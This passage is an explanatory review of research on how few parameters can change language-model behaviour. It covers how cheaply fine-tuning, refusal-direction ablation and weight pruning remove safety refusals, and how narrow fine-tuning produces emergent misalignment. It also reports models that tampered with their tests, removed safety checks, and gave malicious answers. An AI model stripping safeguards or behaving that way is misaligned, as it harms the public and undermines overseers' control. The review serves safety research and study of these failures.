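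The harder tests show the same pattern. In the second experiment by Morris and colleagues, 13 numbers raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. On the same tests, Kulkarni and colleagues' scores for the untrained model average 51.4% when it always picks the most likely next word. The two teams used different prompts and grading, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, most of the gain from the 13 numbers could have come from presenting answers in a form that the first team's grader accepted. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge may already be in the model, so that only its style has to change, for instance towards longer answers.

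Prior exposure may also have helped, since Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If the models had practised on near-copies of the test, high scores would be particularly easy to bring out, and the results would be weaker evidence about tasks that are new to the models.

Tiny adapters did have clear effects on some other models. Kulkarni and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction training, on the grade-school problems. It scored 64.9% when it chose each word at random according to its probabilities and 88.0% when it always picked the most likely word. Adapters of four numbers raised the first score by 9.8 points but lowered the second by one or two. The adapters had made the model more consistent at producing answers it could already give.

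An adapter of two numbers raised a smaller maths model's score on grade-school problems from 41.5% to 68.8%, although results varied widely between runs. Part of the gain came because the model no longer got stuck repeating itself, which had ruined many answers it was already able to get right.

The method worked poorly outside the Qwen family. On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, adapters with up to four parameters changed scores on the two main tests by no more than 1.9 points. Ordinary LoRA adapters with tens of millions of parameters raised the grade-school scores of Llama and Mistral by about 19 points, so those two models had ability that the small adapters missed because they used too few random directions.

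Kulkarni and colleagues also showed that a search can find a tiny adapter without the usual training methods. Because there are so few numbers to choose, a program can try a setting, count how many problems the model solves, and use the results so far to pick the next setting. For adapters of up to four numbers, this matched or beat reinforcement learning on most of the models, with about 30% of the computation. It also used no more memory than running the model, so hardware that can run a model may be enough to adjust it this way. The advantage faded for larger adapters because the number of possible settings grows too quickly to search.

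### Changing how a robot carries things

Developers already train models to find the right answers to maths tests. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) used TinyLoRA for a change that the original training had not aimed at. Their model has about seven billion weights and controls a simulated robot arm. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. The researchers rewarded it for carrying objects higher and penalised it if it completed fewer than 90% of its tasks.

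An evolutionary search, which tries random variations and builds on the best ones, was used to train 256 numbers on two tasks from a set of ten. The robot then carried objects 120 mm higher in one task and 135 mm higher in the other, and still succeeded in 92% of attempts. In a third task, not used for training, it carried a bowl 74 mm higher and succeeded 80% of the time. Adding the word "high" to the instruction made almost no difference. Artificially increasing the activity of units associated with the word "up" made the robot fail more often without reliably raising the objects.

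Success on the eight untrained tasks fell from 96% to 24%. An adapter with very few numbers can still change a model a great deal, because those numbers act on many weight matrices at once. In one case, an adapter of eight numbers cut success on the untrained tasks to 64% while raising the carrying height by only about 4 mm.

Scaling down the change recovered much of the lost ability. Tcheng and Zhu used reinforcement learning to train another 256-number adapter. With it, the robot carried objects an average of 65 mm higher, but its success rate on the untrained tasks fell to 54%. When they multiplied the adapter by 0.6, the robot still carried objects 32 mm higher, and the success rate returned to 93%. This scaling is the same operation as choosing λ for a task vector. Adapters with more numbers generally gave a better trade-off, up to a point, so the shortest specification that changes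 a behaviour may not be the one that does the least damage.

These results come from simulation, with one training run for each setting. They also concern how the robot acted, not its goal. The adapter changed the route the bowl took, but the written instruction still determined where the bowl should go.

### From bringing out a skill to installing an objective

These experiments rewarded correct answers or a harmless style of movement, and none gave a model an objective that its earlier training opposed. They therefore show that a few numbers can bring out or adjust an ability the model already has. Whether a few numbers can also install a new objective depends partly on the objective.

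An objective made of familiar concepts could have a short specification. A language model's training text describes many aims, such as making money or winning an argument, and an adapter might only have to make one of them more influential. An objective that depends on many arbitrary details would need a longer specification. For example, a list of 30 random eight-digit account numbers contains about 800 bits of information, so a 208-bit adapter cannot store it, however capable the model is. Somebody who wanted an agent to act on that list would have to supply it another way, such as in the instructions.

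Reinforcement learning also requires the model to succeed occasionally. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, all four attempts at a problem earned the same reward in 83% to 97% of groups, nearly always because every attempt had failed. Those groups provided no training signal. Goal-conditioned agents in large mazes have the same problem when they almost never reach the target. An objective that requires a long chain of unfamiliar actions would be hard to install through reward alone, even if a short adapter for it exists.

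Removing a habit avoids both difficulties, because the model already has the ability and the adapter doesn't need to store new facts. The two numbers that helped a maths model stop repeating itself are a harmless example. A model that knows how to answer dangerous requests may refuse them out of a similar habit, and small adapters can remove that too.

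## How easily does safety training come off?

Researchers have tried harder to stop language models from refusing harmful requests than to remove any other behavior. In 2023 they found that a handful of training examples could remove most of a model's refusals, and by 2024 they could do it without training.

### Early fine-tuning experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested two chat models with extensive safety training. Llama 2 7B Chat was open-weight, so they could train it themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closed, but its developer, OpenAI, offered a service that fine-tuned it on customers' data. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 examples of a harmful request followed by a harmful answer. They then tried 330 other requests, from 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. Another language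 model, GPT-4, scored the harm in each answer from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 10 harmful examples | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Harmless instructions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
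| Harmless instructions | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |

*Share of prohibited requests whose answers received the top score for harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo has two starting rates because the experiments used different standing instructions.*

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning Llama 2 took ten examples and only five weight updates, whereas safety training uses thousands or millions of examples. Afterwards, the models answered many kinds of harmful requests. None of the test requests appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the models had not just memorised a few forbidden answers.

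The last two rows of the table involve no attacker. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and safety still got worse, though less than in the attacks. They suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that practice at being helpful works against refusing. A school that fine-tunes a chatbot for its pupils could therefore weaken the safeguards without noticing. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training on only harmless examples could still compromise safety in later models. The strength of attacks varied a great deal between models, however, and did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

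OpenAI's screening of customers' uploaded data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 gave all 100 the top score for harm, so better screening was possible. But Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, and every screening tool they tried, including GPT-4, missed them. Fine-tuning on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that moderated fine-tuning services still failed to stop customers from removing safeguards.

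In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, the most capable open-weight model when it came out, to stop it refusing harmful requests. They trained a LoRA adapter on one GPU for less than $200, including the cost of the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the modified one refused 5. A person read all the modified model's answers to check for refusals that automatic matching had missed.

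The change also extended beyond the adapter's training data. When Lermen and colleagues added 103 requests to infringe copyright to the test, a category absent from the training data, the overall refusal rate rose only to 1.9%. They kept the modified weights, the training data and the exact method private.

*Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the successor to Llama 2, it took half an hour on a single GPU. The changes fit in an adapter file of less than 100 megabytes, so one person can do the training and others can add the file to their own copies of the model.

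### A direction for refusal

Fine-tuning shows that refusals come off easily but not what changes inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at the activations directly. They ran 13 open-weight chat models, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights, on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They recorded the activations just after each request, before the model began its reply, and compared the averages:

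r = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

A request's topic, length and wording all affect the activations. Averaging over many requests cancels most of these effects, and the difference r keeps what consistently separates the two sets. Each layer of the network gives its own r, so the researchers picked the one that affected refusals the most and everything else the least.

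To remove the direction, they subtracted from the activations x whatever part of them pointed along it:

x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to a length of 1. Suppose the activations had only two entries, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 11). The product r̂·x is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10, so the calculation subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) and leaves (−4, 3). The new activations have no component along r̂, since 0.6 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = 0. This is like flattening a solid object onto the floor, which removes each point's height but keeps its position on the floor. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, the calculation leaves 4,095 independent directions unchanged.

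The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests with the direction intact. Removing it reduced refusals, and the models produced harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues also ran the reverse test, adding r to the activations for harmless requests. The models then refused those too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. The two tests together are much stronger evidence than either alone, because removing a direction might stop refusals by doing general damage, but such damage would not make a model refuse harmless requests.

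An operator can make the removal permanent with a rank-1 change to the affected weight matrices. This change has the same form as the smallest LoRA adapter but requires no training, because simple arithmetic determines it once r is known. The specification is therefore a list of a few thousand numbers. The method also needs no examples of harmful answers.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the permanently edited Qwen models gave harmful answers 78% to 84% of the time. The edited Llama 2 models did so only 4% to 23% of the time with their developer's default instructions, which include explicit safety guidelines, but 61% to 80% of the time without those instructions. Anyone who runs these models on their own hardware can leave the instructions out.

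Later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, rather than a single one. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which showed that removing one well-chosen direction is often enough to disable refusal. But it left open whether removing one would be enough in a much larger model.

### A test on a model with 320 billion weights

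*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, September 2026) applied the method to an open-weight model with 320 billion weights, more than four times as many as the largest model Arditi and colleagues had tested. The model also had a different design, in which each piece of text passes through only a small selection of the network's parts. The researchers removed a single direction and used a language model from another developer to judge whether each reply was a refusal.

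| Test | Requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 97.0% (91.5–99.0) | 8.0% (4.1–15.0) |
| HarmBench | 150 | 92.0% (86.5–95.4) | 16.7% (11.6–23.4) |
| StrongREJECT | 150 | 99.3% (96.3–99.9) | 38.0% (30.6–46.0) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 50 | 100% (92.9–100) | 48.0% (34.8–61.5) |

*Brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the true rate could plausibly lie from the measured one given the number of requests.*

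The intervals before and after the change are far apart on every test, so chance cannot explain the drop in refusals. Removing a random direction left refusals unchanged, so the drop is not something any similar edit would cause. The drop was also about as large on requests that were not used to find the direction.

The remaining refusals were concentrated in requests involving violence, sexual content and hate, and they persisted even when Shi and colleagues removed up to 12 directions fitted to those subjects. The tests with the fewest remaining refusals consisted largely of requests for illegal procedures. This pattern carries a greater risk of misuse than the reverse would, because instructions for committing a crime are more useful to an attacker than hateful text.

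The study covers one model, and its authors work for a company that argues security researchers need models that will engage with harmful material. But it does show that the model's larger size and new design did not protect its refusals from a two-year-old method.

### Do refusals depend on the first few words?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama 2 7B Chat started 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

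A pretrained model has already learned that a text which opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore make the model look safe just by making it more likely to open with a refusal. In a comparison of safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, the two differed most in their predictions for the first few words of a reply and much less after that. When a reply already began with harmful text, the safety-trained models often continued it, and their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

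Training methods may encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets far into a harmful answer, so training almost never penalizes what it would have written there.

If safety training changes only the first few words of a model's answers, it should be quick to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four weight updates and to 87.9% after six, and the largest changes were in the first few words of its answers.

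Safety training need not be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard training method with one that introduces its material in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens (words or parts of words) of the reply, the staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted special markers into harmful replies and examined the model's activations there. The signal that the text was harmful grew clearer as the reply went on, even though the model was no longer acting on it.

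### Is safety stored in a small part of the weights?

Another explanation is that refusals depend on so few weights that a small change can disable them. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of Llama 2 chat models for their importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions. They then zeroed the weights that mattered for refusing but not for following ordinary instructions.

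Removing less than 3% of the model's weights cut the share of harmful requests it refused from 100% to under 10%. Its accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 independent directions in the weight matrices, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect.

Wei and colleagues had to select the weights carefully, however. When they removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, without sparing those that also served ordinary use, accuracy fell to about 35%. A model has to understand what a request involves before it can refuse to help with fraud, and it uses the same abilities for harmless tasks. The 3% covers only the part of the refusal mechanism that nothing else depends on.

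The small size of this region explains why deleting it removes refusals, but not why fine-tuning does. If fine-tuning worked by overwriting the region, freezing the region should protect refusals. Wei and colleagues froze up to 67% of the weights, starting with those most important to safety, and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. With ten examples, freezing cut the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, the share fell only from 94% to 89%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes through the network that bypass the original mechanism.

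### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest that safety training comes off easily because it uses much less data than pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a compressed version of its training data, and predicts that further training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

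They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the weak spring a long way and the stiff one hardly at all. Pretraining is the stiff spring and safety training is the weak one, so almost any fine-tuning mainly disturbs the safety training. This would account for why fine-tuning on harmless data also does damage, which is hard to explain if only harmful examples teach a model to stop refusing.

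To test the idea, Ji and colleagues trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster, and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, as the theory predicts for a model already close to its pretrained behaviour. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If that trend continued, safety training would become easier to undo as models grew, but the largest model in the comparison had only 7 billion weights.

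The researchers also report that a model is easier to train back towards an earlier stage than forward to a later one. In every comparison, its prediction error during training was lower when it was trained back. This is weaker evidence because the two directions used different text, and answers from the earlier stage may just have been easier to predict.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a theory that connects drift with the importance of early words. A change to the tenth word of a reply matters only when the model has first produced the nine words before it. If each of those nine had a 50% chance of appearing, the model would produce all nine about once in 500 replies. Changes to the first word affect every reply, so they do the most to make a model safer or less safe.

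The theory also divides the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current state. The rebound pushes against whichever behaviour is dominant, so strong misalignment should also be easy to reverse. In Ji and colleagues' account, by contrast, the pull is always towards the larger dataset. Huang and colleagues also found that models whose safety behaviour had worn off relearned it faster than they had first learned it, so fine-tuning had apparently suppressed the earlier training without erasing it. The mathematics assumes that training on one example affects the model's other answers in much the same way throughout fine-tuning.

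### Can safety be separated from general learning?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of directions specific to safety in five models with up to 7 billion weights and did not find one. If one existed, developers could shield it and let customers fine-tune everything else.

The researchers started with the task vector from each model's safety training and identified the directions in which it was strongest. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. Both kinds of training were more effective when restricted to these directions than to random ones, so the model appears to be sensitive to any kind of training along them.

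Filtering failed for the same reason. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of one-fifth harmful answers and four-fifths maths, then removed the part of the change that lay along the supposed safety directions. This made the models less harmful but also worse at maths. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with maths fine-tuning than with the original safety training. The activations for harmful and harmless requests also overlapped heavily.

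These results seem to conflict with the discovery of a refusal direction because the two kinds of experiment measured different things. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that account for most of the variation in weights or activations, but a direction can control one behaviour while accounting for very little of that variation. They also recorded activations at the end of the generated text, whereas Arditi and colleagues recorded them between the request and the reply, where a decision to refuse would show up.

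Most plausibly, the final step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it is narrow and easy to disable, while the knowledge behind that step is spread through the model and shared with its other abilities. That would explain why attackers can remove refusals by targeting one direction, and why defenders can't protect refusals by guarding a few directions. No experiment has yet tested this explanation as a whole, and the explanations based on early words and on drift could also be true.

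### Losing refusals without gaining a goal

Before any of these changes, a user's instruction set the model's goal unless the model refused. Afterwards, the model rarely refuses, so the instruction nearly always sets the goal. The model still writes a holiday itinerary when asked, but it now also writes a fraudulent letter. Shi and colleagues gave their edited model 250 harmless questions that sounded sensitive, and it refused none of them, whereas the original had refused six.

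A model that no longer refuses a harmful request may still represent it as harmful. *Minionese* describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some attacks suppressed refusal but left the model's internal assessment of the request intact. That assessment no longer affected the reply, but nothing in the experiment gave the model a harmful aim.

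Fine-tuning on harmful answers is less precise than deleting a direction, because the model also learns from the content of those answers and may change in other ways. But losing refusals does not by itself give a model a goal. It lets the user choose the goal, including goals that the developer tried to rule out, and another user could then give the same model a harmless one.

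## Can one direction change a model's character as well as its refusals?

A model that has lost its refusals still answers harmless questions much as it did before, but fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour more broadly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for ordinary Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task is called emergent misalignment.

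### From insecure code to bad character

The main test used eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, including one about what the model would do as a world leader. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, give the reported rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open-weight coding model with 32 billion weights. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention answers that called for the end of humanity and others that told users to electrocute themselves.

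Betley and colleagues also ran two comparisons, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples were flawed too, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The two sets of insecure examples imply different kinds of assistant, one that supplies a flaw the user asked to see and one that slips a flaw into code the user will trust.

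Training data without code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

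These results differ from a loss of refusals. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested misaligned models that gave harmful answers to harmless questions. The models' responses to a standard set of harmful requests changed little and showed no strong sign of misalignment.

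Reinforcement learning can also produce the effect. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though such scores carry little information. The researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

### A single column and row of weights

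If the change is easy to specify, a very small adapter should be able to make it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025 with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. According to Wang and colleagues' description of that work, a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix was enough. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. Some models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent.

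In a companion paper, Soligo and colleagues found a direction for misalignment with the same method that had produced the refusal direction. They subtracted a fine-tuned model's activations in its aligned answers from those in its misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to the original model's activations made that model misaligned. Removing it made many different misaligned models better behaved, including ones trained on other data, so the fine-tunes had apparently converged on a similar direction.

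Training a model on bad medical advice can affect its views on world government, even though a lesson limited to medicine would also fit the examples. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues argued that the broad lesson is easier to learn. They found that the general solution is more stable than the narrow one and reaches a lower loss, the measure of error in predicting the training answers that training tries to reduce. This may be partly because a narrow solution must make the model check that the subject is medicine before giving bad advice, and behave normally otherwise. Training only on medical examples never rewards that check.

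### Finding a trait and measuring it

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that Chen and colleagues compute persona vectors with the same subtraction, applied to answers that show a trait, such as flattery or malice, and answers that do not. Besides steering a model, the vector can be used to measure a trait. The further an answer's activations point along the vector, the more strongly the answer expresses the trait. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Chen and colleagues use this measure to screen datasets before training for examples that would push a model towards an unwanted trait.

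Chen and colleagues also found that adding the vector for a bad trait during fine-tuning can stop the model from acquiring that trait. The vector already produces the behavior that the training data would teach, so training pushes the weights less toward it. When Drake and Eberstadt instead subtracted the misalignment direction while fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, apparently because the weights overcompensated. Random directions of the same size did not raise the rate.

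Persona vectors require somebody to name the trait first, but Wang and colleagues started without a named trait. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning, steered the model with each of the 1,000 that seemed most relevant, and found ten that controlled misalignment especially well.

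The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, so the researchers called it "toxic persona". Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtraction worked almost completely on the model trained on insecure code but less well on the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering strong enough to cause misalignment also made some replies incoherent or cut them short.

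The toxic persona feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. It also gave earlier warning than the misalignment test when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data. The test detected nothing until the data contained about 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code, but the feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data.

Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate the many kinds of people in its text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whichever of these personas would give such answers, along with those personas' other traits. The written reasoning of some of the reasoning models directly supports this idea, because before answering they sometimes described themselves as playing a "bad boy" character instead of ChatGPT.

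### Using the same property for safety

A small amount of good data may restore a model's character after bad data has changed it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, an unrelated subject, brought it down to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after further training. The model fine-tuned on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one fine-tuned on secure code. Training on another subject may therefore have suppressed the broad misalignment but left more of the habit of writing insecure code.

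Weight arithmetic can adjust a trait more directly. Fierro and Roger (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracted one set of weight changes from the other. The subtraction cancels out what both copies learned, such as the format of the examples, and leaves a task vector for the trait.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, applied similar arithmetic to a whole set of principles. They started from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, a long document on how the models should behave. Claude turned its principles into about 18,000 synthetic documents, which were either conversations about difficult decisions or stories about a well-behaved AI. A second collection came from a handbook on careful work that said nothing about values. The researchers trained one LoRA adapter on each collection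 and used the difference:

W′ = W + α(A_cB_c − A_kB_k)

Here c marks the adapter trained on the constitution, k marks the control adapter, and α sets the strength. For a model with 4 billion weights, the combined adapter has about 426,000 numbers, or one for every 9,400 weights. Another version of the method, which used steering vectors whose strength depends on the activations, had about 330,000 numbers.

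Neither collection contained a harmful request, but training on the constitution collection made the model harder to misuse. The largest gains came in conversations where an attacker built up to a harmful request over several messages. The constitution adapter alone increased the share of failed attacks by about 15 percentage points, and subtracting the control adapter raised the gain to about 30 points. The control adapter alone made the model easier to attack, much as harmless fine-tuning weakened the chat models that Qi and colleagues studied.

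At normal strength, the adapters also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made it worse at coding and using software tools. The effects were smaller and more variable in models from three other families, none with more than 8 billion weights. Lowet and Kurzeja designed the adapters for companies that run a model on their own servers and can turn up α when a conversation looks suspicious. They did not test attackers who can optimise against the adapter.

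### How robust is the effect?

Several studies from 2026 complicate the idea of a single direction for bad character. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, using adapters of different ranks.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
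| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

*One training run for each rank. The last column leaves out answers written as code, which became more common at higher ranks.*

When the researchers trained all the weights, the rate was about 0.3%, so behaviour changed most broadly when the change to the weights was smallest. They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little room to build a new mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens a persona the model already has, while a larger change has room to learn the narrow skill without the persona. This fits the earlier point that a short specification can select an existing behaviour but can't store many new details. The researchers also found that moving towards the persona reduced the training loss at the start of fine-tuning but made almost no difference after full fine-tuning.

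This pattern depends on the model and the data. Models from the same family with 7 and 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers about 2% of the time or less at every rank. But training all the weights on bad medical advice still made the 32-billion-weight model give misaligned answers about 22% of the time, and the 7-billion-weight model about 24%. Full fine-tuning on insecure code also misaligned GPT-4o. Nobody can yet predict from the size of a model or an adapter alone whether it will become misaligned.

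Drake and Eberstadt also found much less overlap between directions than Soligo and colleagues' results suggested. They compared the directions produced by four datasets, using a measure on which 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Code and medicine scored 0.27, and the other pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.12. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the direction found with insecure code did not reduce them.

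The same study tested a rival explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier alignment, which resembles the drift towards pretraining that Ji and colleagues described. Drake and Eberstadt found that their fine-tuned chat models had all moved back towards the pretrained model by similar amounts, whether they trained on secure or insecure code, but only the adapters trained on insecure code also moved towards the misaligned persona. The drift therefore didn't account for the malicious answers.

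Response length may explain some of the reports of rapid recovery. Rao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, but the researchers saw this turn only in the first phase of training.

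Their study covers one model and mainly one dataset, so it doesn't refute the finding that GPT-4o recovered after 120 examples, though the same check would be worth running on GPT-4o. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that good data on almost any subject and type of task restored alignment in models from three families. The finding that models can be realigned seems well supported, but how quickly is less certain.

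Domingues and colleagues questioned the usual eight-question test. They fine-tuned 8 open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model fine-tuned on medical data would not count as a broad change. Their score is how much a behaviour worsened after fine-tuning, divided by how much it could have worsened. If a behaviour rises from 20% of answers to 60%, it has worsened by 40 of a possible 80 points and scores 0.5.

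The old eight-question test gave a fair idea of how much a model had changed overall, but not of which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on the test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the test but had become more discriminatory. Two models that look equally misaligned may therefore have quite different faults, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad character varies along a single dimension.

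Susceptibility also varied widely, with average scores from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and no clear link to size. The two newest models changed least. Newer models may be more resistant, but Qwen3.8-27B's low score might also reflect its unusual design, in which the adapters left an important part of most layers untouched. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run. Fine-tuning on matched harmless data caused almost no change, so the effect in the susceptible models was not just a product of the questions or of fine-tuning in general.

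### A changed goal or a changed manner?

A model asked what it would do with absolute power can answer like a villain from a novel or film without pursuing any goal, so the question tests how the model talks about power. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o, it answered in the style of a comically evil character. Several of the other features that controlled misalignment responded to sarcasm or satire, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than the other models.

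Sarcasm can't be the whole explanation, because subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment with fewer absurd answers. Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that checked their code. These models scored zero on the usual misalignment questions, but in scenarios where removing a safety check would help with an assigned objective, they removed it more often than models that had not learned to cheat. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o also increased this kind of sabotage. But the scenarios supplied the objective, so the models may have been pursuing an assigned goal with less restraint.

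Misaligned behaviour can also depend heavily on context. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models on bad medical advice that always came with an unusual formatting instruction. With that instruction, 12% to 23% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1% or less without it. Paraphrases of the instruction also produced misaligned answers, though less often, in the model where Saxena tried them.

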